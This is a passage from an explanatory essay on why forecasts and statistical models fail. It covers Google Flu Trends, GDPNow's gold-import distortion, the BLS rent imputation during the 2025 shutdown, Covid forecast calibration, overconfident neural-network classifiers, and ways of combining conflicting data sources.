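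Neither would have caused two years of errors if the model had used the official figures as they came in. According to Google Research's *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, engineers used the CDC's data to fit the original system, which then ran through the season without new CDC data. So its estimates could be double the official figures for weeks without any correction to the model. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) added a correction based on the previous three weeks of Flu Trends estimates and official figures. This reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13.

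Google's first repair, for the 2013–14 season, dampened the effect of media coverage but still didn't use the CDC's figures. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and that the estimated peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Google began to use the CDC's figures continuously in the 2014–15 season. In August 2015, it stopped publishing its own estimates and offered the search data to research institutions instead, as Google Research announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015).

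### Repeating last week's figure

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Flu Trends with about the simplest rule possible, the "recency heuristic", which predicts that the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness will be the same this week as last week. Over all the weeks with Flu Trends estimates, from March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Flu Trends by 0.38.

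The comparison was slightly unfair to Flu Trends, because it used the CDC's final figures, after backfill. Someone who applied the rule at the time would have had only the first version of the previous week's figure. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with first versions where they could get them, the rule's error was 0.27 and that of Flu Trends was 0.42, so the rule was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

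The rule can hardly produce obvious nonsense, but like the hospital's "12%", it gives a health department no new information. Flu Trends was supposed to improve on the rule but did worse on average.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue that simple rules do well in unstable conditions because they do not depend on old data that may no longer apply. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021), the Oxford econometrician Jennifer Castle argues instead that the rule works because it is adaptable, and that its simplicity is irrelevant. A model that always predicts the same constant is even simpler, but it is useless once the average changes.

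Suppose a weekly figure fluctuates around a constant average with variance σ², and then the average suddenly shifts by d. A model that still uses the old average has an expected squared error of σ² + d² every week until somebody refits it. A forecast that repeats last week's figure misses the shift only in the first week. After that, its expected squared error is 2σ², because last week's figure and this week's both contain random noise. Repeating last week's figure is therefore less accurate than a well-fitted model while the average stays constant, but more accurate after any shift larger than one standard deviation of the noise.

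It does badly when the figure keeps moving in one direction. Castle notes that it cannot forecast an exponentially growing epidemic, such as Omicron in December 2021, because its predictions are always one step behind.

In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that sudden shifts are a serious problem for forecasters, but they think it is more useful to ask which model suits which situation. They also tried a rule that repeats last week's change instead of last week's level, and another that repeats only part of that change. For flu, these were at best slightly more accurate than the original rule.

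Castle seems to be right that the accuracy comes from correction. Kandula and Shaman's corrected version of Flu Trends was more complicated than the original, but also more accurate. Its errors were even smaller than those in the CDC's first figures, which are based on incomplete reports. The searches did contain useful information about flu, but the model needed regular correction from the official data. That correction depends on recent official figures, though, and it can't do much in the first week or two of a new problem, before anyone has measured an error.

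### Gold and GDPNow

Economic nowcasts have the same weakness. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes GDPNow, a running estimate of how fast the US economy is growing in the current quarter, before the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) releases the official figure. Like the official figure, it is an annual rate, roughly the quarter's growth multiplied by four.

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up what people, companies and governments spend, then subtracting imports, because some of that spending goes on goods made abroad. An imported car adds the same amount to spending and to imports, so it cancels out. A gold bar that an investor imports and puts in a vault does not count as spending, so subtracting it would make production look smaller than it was. The BEA therefore adjusts its import figures for gold. GDPNow did not, which hardly mattered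 for years because gold imports were small.

In early 2025, traders shipped large amounts of gold to New York. According to *The Switch* (Higgins, 2025), imports of gold bars rose from $2.1 billion in November 2024 to $28.7 billion in January 2025. Patrick Higgins, who created GDPNow, thinks much of this was gold from London that Swiss refineries had recast into bars that the New York market accepts.

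The GDPNow estimate for the first quarter fell from +2.3% to −1.5% on 28 February, then to −2.8% on 3 March. Mish attributes part of the first fall, but none of the second, to gold imports in *How Did Gold Imports Exacerbate the Huge Decline in GDPNow Nowcast*, a blog post that draws on an email exchange with Higgins. The lowest estimate was −3.7% on 1 April, according to the Atlanta Fed's record for the quarter.

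Higgins calculated how large the effect could have been. Gold imports averaged $29.1 billion a month in January and February, about $22.2 billion more than in the previous quarter. Over a year, this comes to $266 billion, or about 0.9% of GDP. A 0.9% drop in one quarter is a drop of about 3.6% at an annual rate. The actual effect on the estimate was a little over half as large, partly because GDPNow gave the monthly trade figures only partial weight and assumed lower gold imports in March.

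A check on gold imports might well have missed the problem. The gold line in the main monthly trade report barely changed, because the report classified the bars as "finished metal shapes". They appeared as gold only in separate figures that the BEA released an hour and a half later. Higgins admits having trouble finding the surge at first.

The Atlanta Fed responded on 6 March by beginning to publish a second estimate that left out trade in gold. It published both estimates until the end of April, when the new version became the standard one. The final estimates for the quarter were −2.7% with gold and −1.5% without. The BEA's first official figure was −0.3%, and *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) later revised it to −0.6%.

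The correction removed only about half of the original error. Higgins (2025), in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*, traces much of the rest to inventories, the goods that companies hold in stock. American companies imported huge amounts of ordinary goods that quarter. Unsold imports should show up in inventories, where they cancel out the subtraction for imports, but the monthly inventory data showed only a small part of the increase. GDPNow therefore subtracted the imports without adding back many of the unsold goods. It estimated that inventories had added 0.3 percentage points to growth, while the BEA's figure was 2.25.

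The BEA did better partly because it manually raised its March inventory figure to account for the surge in imports. A model that mechanically follows the published monthly data could not have predicted that adjustment. The official figure treated as the truth here was partly a human judgement about the same distorted data.

It is hard to say how bad the original estimate was. A decline of 2.7% looked absurd to many economists, and the average professional forecast in April was growth of between zero and 1%. GDPNow's estimate was much too low, but it correctly showed that the economy had shrunk. If the Atlanta Fed had replaced its estimate with the professional average, the result would have been closer to the official figure but would have wrongly shown growth.

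The correction also delays the use of data unrelated to gold. About a week before the full trade report, the government releases a less detailed version that includes gold bars in a broad category called industrial supplies and materials. The Atlanta Fed cannot separate out the gold, so it now ignores the whole category until the full report arrives. This keeps gold from distorting the estimate, but it also excludes the early data on oil, steel and everything else in the category.

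The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025) cites Higgins's 2021 warning that unusual events would continue to cause errors. The gold adjustment deals with one such event, and the inventory error in the same quarter came from another.

### The rents nobody collected

Google and the Atlanta Fed received misleading data, but in October 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had almost none. The federal government was shut down from 1 October until 12 November because Congress had failed to agree on funding, so BLS could not collect October prices for the consumer price index, the main American measure of inflation.

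Rents were the most awkward part because of how the index uses them. Rents change slowly, so BLS divides its sample of homes into six panels and surveys each panel only twice a year, the first in January and July, the second in February and August, and so on. Each month, it divides the current panel's rents by the same homes' rents six months earlier. It then takes the sixth root of that ratio to get the average monthly change, and multiplies last month's index by the result.

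Suppose rents rise by 3% every six months. The ratio for each panel is 1.03, and its sixth root is about 1.0049, so the index rises by about 0.49% a month. If it starts at 400, it reaches about 402 after one month.

In October, BLS should have surveyed the homes it had last visited in April, but it collected no rents. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the program first estimates a missing rent from the rents of similar homes surveyed in the same month. If there are none, it copies the last rent collected for that home. This is a sensible last resort when a few tenants don't answer the door, but in October the program used it for the entire panel. It compared April's rents with April's rents, got a ratio of exactly 1, and left the index where it had been in September.

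BLS applied the same rule to other goods and services, where the effect was mostly short-lived. It copied September's prices into October and then compared them with the prices collected in November, so November's change made up for the missing month. For rents, November's figures came from a different panel, which BLS had last surveyed in May. BLS correctly measured one month's growth from that panel but added it to an index that was already too low. The index stayed too low until BLS surveyed the April panel again.

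In April 2026, the program compared the new rents with the copied ones, which were really a year old. In the example, the ratio is 1.03 × 1.03, or 1.0609, and its sixth root is about 1.0099. The index therefore rises by 0.99% in one month, twice the normal rate. If g is the normal monthly factor, the index should have grown by a factor of g in both October and April. Instead, it stayed flat in October and grew by a factor of g² in April, so the total change is the same.

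In May 2026, BLS published a comparison with four other ways it could have filled the gap. The "backcast" method used November's change for October too. The "interpolate" method averaged the changes for September and November. The "forecast" method used the April panel's average change since 2021. The "categorical average" method randomly assigned each home a rise, a fall or no change in rent, based on how often each had occurred in the panel since 2021, then applied the average change for that outcome. BLS ran this last method with and without its usual adjustment for the ageing of buildings.

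| Method | Change in October | Annual change to March | Change in April | Annual change to April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published index | 0.00% | 2.56% | 0.49% | 2.79% |
| Backcast | 0.24% | 2.81% | 0.26% | 2.81% |
| Interpolate | 0.26% | 2.83% | 0.23% | 2.80% |
| Forecast | 0.44% | 3.01% | 0.05% | 2.79% |
| Categorical, without ageing | 0.49% | 3.06% | 0.00% | 2.79% |
| Categorical, with ageing | 0.53% | 3.11% | −0.04% | 2.79% |

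The figures in the table are for tenants' rents, and the monthly changes are calculated from the index levels that BLS gives. By April 2026, all the versions had reached nearly the same level, between 445.02 and 445.10. BLS correctly takes this as confirmation that the effect of the copied rents would disappear. But the method of calculation makes the versions converge for almost any number used for October, so the comparison does not show that zero was a good choice for the six months in between.

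The table contains some evidence about that. The published rise of 0.49% in April covers two turns of the same panel, so the average rise per turn was about 0.24%. The backcast and the interpolation came very close to this. The two methods based on history since 2021 were too high, because rents had been rising faster in those years, and they would have left almost no increase for April. They were probably about as far from the truth as the zero was, in the opposite direction. We can't be certain, because nobody knows how the panel's rent increases were split between the two halves of the year.

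The zero also distorted the trend. In the published figures, annual rent inflation rose from 2.56% in March to 2.79% in April, but in all of the alternatives it was flat or fell. Owners' equivalent rent, the estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, rose from 3.09% to 3.29% in the published index and fell in every other version. Anyone who relied on the published figures would have thought that housing inflation was picking up in the spring.

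### Why BLS kept the rule

Economists criticised BLS for using a zero when rents had clearly been rising. BLS did not really dispute this, and in an article it called an unchanged October "an unlikely economic reality". It also acknowledged that copying old prices usually makes inflation look too low when prices are rising. It defended the zero by saying it should not override the program at the last minute.

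BLS gave three reasons for not changing its method. An untested change could have looked like unscientific manipulation of the data. A new method would have needed vetting, public notice and a comment period. And BLS had built and tested its software for the existing rules, so changing the software would have delayed the November index and several later ones.

The first reason would apply even if BLS had had plenty of time. Pensions, tax brackets and many contracts depend on the consumer price index. If officials can replace implausible numbers with better ones whenever they like, people may suspect them of replacing inconvenient ones too. A documented rule that gives a wrong answer in a known direction has an advantage here, because outsiders can work out the error and correct for it.

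The other two reasons explain why BLS could not change the method in December 2025, but not why it had no better method ready. Copying the last rent was already the official last resort, and anyone could have worked out in advance what it would do if a whole panel was missing. BLS also objected that interpolation is slow because it needs November's data. That would not have mattered much in this case, because BLS never issued an October index and had November's rents by the time it calculated the November index.

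BLS did interpolate to calculate its seasonal adjustments, which needed a continuous series. It filled in the missing October values with the geometric mean of the September and November index levels. Its tables still show a dash for October, so readers can see that there was no measurement, but BLS still built the November index on the copied rents.

The rule BLS used is nearly the same as the one that beat Flu Trends, since both repeat the last known figure. This works fairly well for flu because the proportion of flu-like visits goes up and down, so the errors roughly cancel out over a few seasons. Rents mostly go up, so repeating an old rent almost always gives a figure that is too low. It would have been better to repeat the last change in rents. In a footnote, BLS mentions the option of reusing September's change, and notes that this would assume October's prices moved exactly as September's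 had. That assumption is unlikely to be exactly right, but it is much more plausible than assuming rents had not moved since April.

BLS now says it may develop a better method for large interruptions like this. If it does so before the next one, the method can go through the usual vetting and public comment, and using it will not look like manipulation.

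## Why a fitted model stays confident outside its experience

Bad or missing data caused most of the failures so far, but a model can also go wrong with good data if the relationship it has learned stops holding. Its prediction interval usually widens too little to warn readers, and some kinds of model become more confident as conditions get less familiar.

### What a prediction interval leaves out

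The simplest example is a straight line through a set of points. Suppose a forecaster fits a line to n observations, which scatter around it with a standard deviation of s. For a new observation at position x, the variance of the forecast error is

variance = s²(1 + 1/n + (x − mean)²/Sxx)

Here "mean" is the average position of the old observations, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from it. The 1 accounts for the scatter of the new observation, the 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x is from the mean.

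With ten points at x = 1 to 10, the mean is 5.5 and Sxx is 82.5. At x = 12, the part in brackets comes to 1.61, so the forecast error has a standard deviation of about 1.27s. For a line fitted to ten points, a 95% interval extends 2.31 standard deviations in each direction, so its half-width is about 2.9s. In the middle of the data the half-width is 2.4s, so the interval at x = 12 is only about a fifth wider.

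If the slope changes by 2s per step after x = 10, the true line at x = 12 is 4s away from the fitted one, well outside the interval. New observations scatter around the true line, so some will still fall inside the interval. It will contain about 70% of them at x = 11, 20% at x = 12 and 3% at x = 13, instead of the intended 95%.

The formula doesn't account for the chance that the slope changes beyond the data, and the ten points look the same whether or not it does. More data from the same range makes the problem slightly worse. With 100 points, the interval's half-width at x = 12 shrinks to about 2.0s, but the slope is just as likely to change.

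A forecaster could allow for a change in slope. If there is a 10% chance that the slope changes by 2s, up or down, the 95% interval at x = 12 has to be about 50% wider to contain the outcome 95% of the time. But the forecaster has to get the 10% and the 2s from somewhere else, such as experience with similar series. The wider interval also makes the forecast less useful in the 90% of cases where the slope doesn't change.

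Elaborate models have the same weakness. Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* describes a model that the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov built with their team to help the University of Illinois reopen in autumn 2020. They allowed for wide ranges in how students would mix, how well testing would work and how many infections would cause no symptoms. But some students who had tested positive went to parties instead of quarantining, which none of the ranges covered. One week into the semester, nearly 800 students had tested positive, more than the model had projected by Thanksgiving.

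Goldenfeld defended the model by saying its purpose was to find out whether the university's plan could work, not to predict the number of cases. That distinction is reasonable, but whether the plan could work also depended on students obeying the rules.

In Fred Hutch's *There's no crystal ball for modeling the pandemic*, the biostatistician Ruth Etzioni argues that modellers should tell the public the one thing they are assuming but cannot really verify. This takes almost no effort and would help readers judge an interval. But modellers can only disclose assumptions they know they are making. Goldenfeld, for example, said his team had not anticipated that students would break the rules.

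### The early IHME death forecasts

In late March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington began publishing forecasts of Covid deaths and hospital demand for every US state. Most other early models simulated how the virus passed from person to person. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, those models generally projected millions of deaths in the US and Europe unless governments intervened, and they could not account for how people would change their behaviour. IHME instead fitted a curve directly to the number of deaths.

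*Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey* gives the formula for the curve. Total deaths up to day t are

(p/2)(1 + erf(α(t − β)))

where p is the eventual total, β is the day of the peak and α determines how quickly the wave rises. The error function, erf, is a standard S-shaped curve, and it implies that deaths per day follow a bell curve, proportional to exp(−α²(t − β)²).

A bell curve is symmetric, so the data from the rise in deaths also determine the decline. If daily deaths two weeks before the peak are half their peak level, the curve requires them to be back at half two weeks after the peak, at one sixteenth after four weeks, and at about one five-hundredth after six. *Awareness-driven Behavior Changes Can Shift the Shape of Epidemics Away from Peaks* points out that real epidemics need not behave like this. If people become more careful as deaths rise and relax as deaths fall,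 deaths can level off into a long plateau.

*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's next-day forecasts with the deaths each state reported. The table shows the percentage of states in which deaths were inside, below or above the forecast's 95% interval.

| Forecast for | Inside | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
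| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

In the first four days, the intervals missed in 51% to 76% of states, when they should have missed in about 5%. Newer data did not help much. For 1 April, forecasts made three days earlier had better coverage than those made the day before.

There are at least two possible explanations for these misses besides the bell curve. One is irregular reporting, since a state that reports few deaths one day may report the backlog the next. That probably caused some of the change between 30 March, when most of the misses were forecasts that were too high, and the next day, when most were too low.

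The other explanation is the type of interval. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) reports that IHME's early releases used asymptotic confidence intervals. A confidence interval covers the uncertainty in the fitted curve but leaves out the scatter of observations around it, which the 1 in the straight-line formula represents. With ten points, a 95% confidence interval in the middle of the data contains a new observation only about half the time, even if the line is exactly right.

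The later forecasts are better evidence about the curve's shape. In April, IHME's intervals became much wider, and most states' deaths fell inside them, but Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the central forecasts. From 17 April to the end of the month, deaths were mostly higher than those forecasts. We would expect this if the real decline was slower than a symmetric curve allows.

In early May, IHME moved to a hybrid that added a simulation of transmission, according to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The intervals narrowed again, and coverage fell to 45% for next-day forecasts and 23% for those three days ahead. This time, most of the forecasts that missed were too high. In six weeks, IHME's intervals had gone from narrow and usually wrong, to so wide that Marchant and colleagues doubted they could guide policy, and back to narrow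 and usually wrong.

### What happened when the trend changed

IHME was one of dozens of groups that sent forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which started in April 2020. Each week, the hub combined the forecasts into an ensemble, usually by taking their median. The hub's baseline model predicted that the coming weeks would be the same as the last one, with an interval based on the size of past week-to-week changes.

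*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of case numbers. As cases rose in the winter of 2020, and again in the Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the reported number less than half the time. The CDC stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases were outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places, at every horizon from one to four weeks.

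At the state level, only 7 of 22 teams' models did better overall than the baseline, which always predicted no change. The baseline beat most teams even when cases were rising or falling. Lopez and colleagues explain that it did so only because its intervals were wider.

The scoring rule shows how this can happen. The score for a single 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it missed, and lower scores are better. Suppose a team forecasts 1,100 cases, with an interval of 1,050 to 1,150, and the baseline forecasts 1,000, with an interval of 600 to 1,400. If there are 1,300 cases, the team's score is 100 + 40 × 150, or 6,100, while the baseline's is 800. The team was closer, but it was far too sure of itself. (The hub's full score combines several intervals with the error of the central forecast, but it also punishes overconfidence.)

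Forecasts of deaths did better. Deaths lag behind cases, so a model can use a rise in reported cases to predict a rise in deaths. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's over 79 weeks, and that its 95% intervals contained the reported deaths 90% of the time. The error of IHME's later model was 21% lower than the baseline's, but its 95% intervals contained the reported deaths only 59% of the time.

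Even for deaths, the models' forecasts were generally too low when deaths were rising and too high when they were falling. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time in some states, such as North Dakota and Florida. In others, such as Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained it at least 95% of the time but were very wide.

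The results from Europe were similar. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) studied a hub that covered 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. For cases one week ahead, the ensemble's typical error was 0.62 times the baseline's, and its intervals were well calibrated. By four weeks ahead, the ratio rose to 0.9 and the intervals became overconfident. For deaths, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.76.

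Sherratt and colleagues connect this to how quickly Covid spreads. One infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so most of the people who will test positive in three or four weeks have not caught the virus yet. A forecast for those weeks is valid only if transmission and testing stay the same. During the study, two new variants arrived and vaccination changed the relationship between cases and deaths.

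Some disease modellers draw a much harsher conclusion from these results. They argue that the forecasts worked when anyone could have guessed the next few weeks from the curve, and failed whenever something changed, which is when people might need a forecast. They think the teams spent years on small improvements in average scores but lacked data on what was changing.

I think this is mostly right for case forecasts more than about two weeks ahead. A 10% improvement on "no change" is little for so much work, and the intervals were unreliable. But it is too harsh on the death forecasts, where the improvement was large. Hospitals also have to plan staff and supplies in weeks when the trend continues.

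Judging models only by how they do at turning points would also be a mistake. Cramer and colleagues point out that this could reward a model that regularly predicts extreme changes, including in the weeks when none occur. Nobody knows at the time whether the current week is a turning point.

The best argument for the hubs is that their combined forecasts were more dependable than almost any single model. The US death ensemble ranked first less often than any other model, but it was in the top half more than 75% of the time. In Europe, the ensemble scored better than 83% of the individual models' results for cases and 91% for deaths. There are exceptions in other diseases, such as West Nile virus in the US, where a historical average of cases beat the ensemble and most models, according to *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*.

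An ensemble can work well with few members. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, recombined the European forecasts for five countries and found that most of the gain usually came from the first four models. Selecting the models that had done best in the previous four weeks brought no clear benefit, perhaps because a model that suited last month's conditions has no particular advantage once they change.

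Taking the median also protects against a single absurd forecast. When Sherratt and colleagues compared ways to combine the European forecasts of deaths one week ahead, the simple mean had 1.81 times the baseline's error and the median had 0.61 times. But the median helps little when most models are wrong in the same direction, as they often were when the trend changed.

### Classifiers that become more confident with distance

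The interval around a straight line gets wider as the forecast moves away from the data, but many neural networks that sort inputs into categories become more confident as the inputs move away from the data they were trained on.

Such a network calculates a score for each category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If a network gives a picture scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "horse", the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the scores are five times as large (10, 5 and 0), the probability of "cat" is about 99.3%.

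The probabilities a network assigns to its categories always add up to 100%, even if the picture shows a bicycle and the network has no category for bicycles. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the categories' scores, so a network that gives every category a very low score can still be almost certain of one of them.

This is the same formula the CDC used for variant shares, where time is the input and each variant's score is a straight line. Far enough into the future, it always predicts a share of almost 100% for the fastest-growing variant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that something similar happens in a very common type of neural network.

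A ReLU network is built from units that output their input or zero, whichever is larger. These units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score changes linearly with the input. Because the number of regions is finite, multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region it never leaves. Each score then changes at a constant rate. If one score has a higher rate than all the others, its lead grows without limit, and the probability of its category approaches 100%.

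The theorem requires that no two categories have exactly the same rates in a region, which Hein and colleagues think is almost always true of a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, with rare exceptions possible. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, where the brightness of a pixel has a minimum and a maximum. A hospital model that accepts any number as a blood test result would be closer to the theorem's assumptions.

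One common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax. Dividing 10, 5 and 0 by 5 brings "cat" back down from 99.3% to 67%. But if the scores keep growing, the probability still approaches 100%, only more slowly. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers will not catch these inputs either, because the model's confidence is high.

Some classifiers do become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples. When an input is far from every example, all the scores approach zero, so the categories get nearly equal probabilities. For ordinary image classifiers, they proposed adding random noise images to the training and penalising confident answers on them. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and also reduced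 it on unrelated real images, with about the same accuracy on the original task. However, the developers have to choose the unfamiliar examples in advance.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on less extreme changes, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. As the distortion increased, the networks became less accurate, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but much less well on heavily distorted ones, because it uses a constant chosen to suit familiar images and keeps it the same for unfamiliar ones.

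Ensembles did best under heavy distortion. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten networks separately, each from a different random starting point, and averaged their probabilities. If one network assigns a 99% probability that a blurred picture shows a cat and another assigns 99% to a dog, the average is about 50% for each, which reflects the uncertainty much better. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit, but making a single network larger did not help with moderate or heavy distortion.

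These results are for networks from 2019 and are a poor guide to how well calibrated today's much larger models are. But they show that good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration elsewhere.

### Models that agree until conditions change

Ensembles help because networks that give the same answers on familiar inputs can give different ones on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call the cause underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The test then gives developers no reason to prefer one of these models, and arbitrary details of the training determine which one they get.

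One example is a simple simulated epidemic. Each infected person passes on the virus at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference, so many combinations of β and D fit them equally well.

The following combinations all give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so infections double about every three and a half days. The last column shows the largest share of the population infected at once, which in this model is 1 − (1 + log R)/R, where R = βD.

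| Infectious period (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 0.6 | 6% |
| 5 days | 0.4 | 15% |
| 10 days | 0.3 | 30% |

A hospital would prepare very differently for 6% than for 30%, but no one can tell from the early data which to expect. D'Amour and colleagues found even larger differences, with peaks orders of magnitude apart. When they fitted the model by computer, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the program happened to start its search.

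This problem differs from that of a line that bends, because D'Amour and colleagues fitted the same model that generated their data, so its form was exactly right throughout. A forecaster could honestly report an interval covering the forecasts from all the combinations that fit, but it would be very wide. Narrowing it would require other information, such as measurements of how long patients remain infectious.

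Neural networks have far more adjustable constants than this, which leaves much more room for hidden differences. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, all were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to about 20%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted ones.

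Two copies also gave different answers about 25% of the time on ordinary images of 113 kinds of object, and 51% of the time on photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, was more accurate and more consistent, but its disagreement rate still rose from 9% to 25%.

In medicine, this kind of difference could affect patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The two copies they compared in detail were calibrated almost identically on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type. A clinic that bought the new camera could have ended up with either copy, and it could not have learned from the original test results which one to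 trust.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model under deliberately changed conditions before anyone relies on it. A test with the fifth camera would have revealed the problem. But someone has to think of the change beforehand and have suitable data, and in the first weeks of a new variant there may be no such data.

Disagreement between copies can provide a warning without anyone having to predict what will change, but not if all the copies have learned the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink, because doctors had drawn marks around the suspicious spots in many of the photographs. Training it 50 times on those photographs would probably have produced 50 networks that all treated ink as a sign of cancer.

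## Limits and filters that block absurd output

Stress tests and ensembles can show where a model is likely to fail, but they do not stop it from giving an absurd number. Developers can also make certain kinds of nonsense impossible, or discard strange data before the model uses them. These precautions work well against familiar errors, but in new conditions they let some nonsense through and sometimes reject correct values.

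### What built-in limits block

The simplest limit is a cap. Suppose a variant made up 60% of cases two weeks ago and 85% last week. A straight line through those shares gives 110% for this week, which a cap reduces to 100%. That share is possible, but it implies that every other variant has died out, and the cap hides the evidence that a straight line was the wrong model. Extrapolating the log-odds works better. The odds rose from 1.5 to about 5.7, and rising by the same factor again would take them to about 21, a share of 96%. But this method rules out only impossible shares, so it can still produce an absurd forecast between 0% and 100%.

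The CDC would not have published its 73% estimate if it had limited the weekly rise in Omicron's share to 20 percentage points. Starting from 12.6%, it would have published 32.6% for the week ending 18 December, much closer to the later estimate of 40.6%. But the limit would have made the next two figures too low, capping them at 52.6% and 72.6% when the CDC's own estimates for those weeks reached 77% and 95.4%. Even 20 points would have seemed a generous limit based on Alpha, which had spread much more slowly.

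An accounting identity is an equation that holds by definition, such as the rule that the shares of all variants add up to 100%. This rule prevents a model from reporting 73% Omicron and 60% Delta, but it also spreads errors, because a model that overestimates one variant's share has to underestimate the others. An identity also doesn't guarantee sensible inputs. GDPNow's arithmetic followed the definition of GDP even when imported gold was distorting the result.

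Physical constraints have similar gaps. An epidemic simulation that moves people between "susceptible", "infected" and "recovered" can never infect more people than exist, but it can still produce a peak of 6% or 30% from the same early data. Weather services use a physical law to check reports from balloons. The thickness of the air between two pressure levels depends on its temperature, so the reported heights and temperatures have to agree. This check catches a digit garbled in transmission, but it misses a faulty thermometer because the station calculates the heights from the measured temperatures, so the two still agree when both are wrong.

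The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also sets limits on incoming data, which catch gross errors such as a temperature of zero kelvin, as Tavolato and Isaksen (2014) explain in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*. But from March to May 2007, Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above freezing with a minus sign, so +10°C would be reported as −10°C. Because −10°C is a possible temperature, only a comparison with other information can expose the error.

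### When two sources disagree

Such a comparison raises the question of which source to believe. Suppose earlier knowledge says that a quantity is about 0, and a new measurement says 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. Bayesian statisticians call the earlier knowledge the prior and the combined result the posterior. If both sources follow normal distributions, the calculation weights each one by 1 divided by its variance:

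posterior mean = (1 × 0 + 1 × 20)/(1 + 1) = 10

posterior variance = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5

The 95% interval runs from about 8.6 to 11.4. The answer is ten standard deviations from either source's value, but its interval is narrower than either source's. The variance would have been the same if the measurement had been 0.1, because the formula does not include the gap between the sources.

This happens because the normal distribution makes large errors extremely unlikely. Its density at a distance of x standard deviations is proportional to exp(−x²/2). A single error of 20 standard deviations therefore has a factor of exp(−200), while two errors of 10 have a combined factor of exp(−100), which is vastly larger. The most probable explanation under this model is therefore that both sources are very wrong.

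A heavy-tailed distribution gives large errors more probability. For example, the density of the Cauchy distribution is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), where x is the error divided by a width of 1, because the distribution has no standard deviation. An error of 20 is therefore only about 400 times less likely than no error. With heavy tails, one large error is more likely than two medium ones, and the answer depends on which source has the heavy tails.

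| Prior | Measurement error | Most probable value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10 |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.1 |
| Cauchy | Normal | 19.9 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | Two equal peaks, near 0 and 20 |

When both have heavy tails, the posterior density at 10 is about 25 times lower than at the peaks. Of the four results, this one probably represents the evidence best, since one source must be badly wrong and nothing in the model indicates which. But if the system has to publish a single number and uses the posterior mean, it publishes 10 again.

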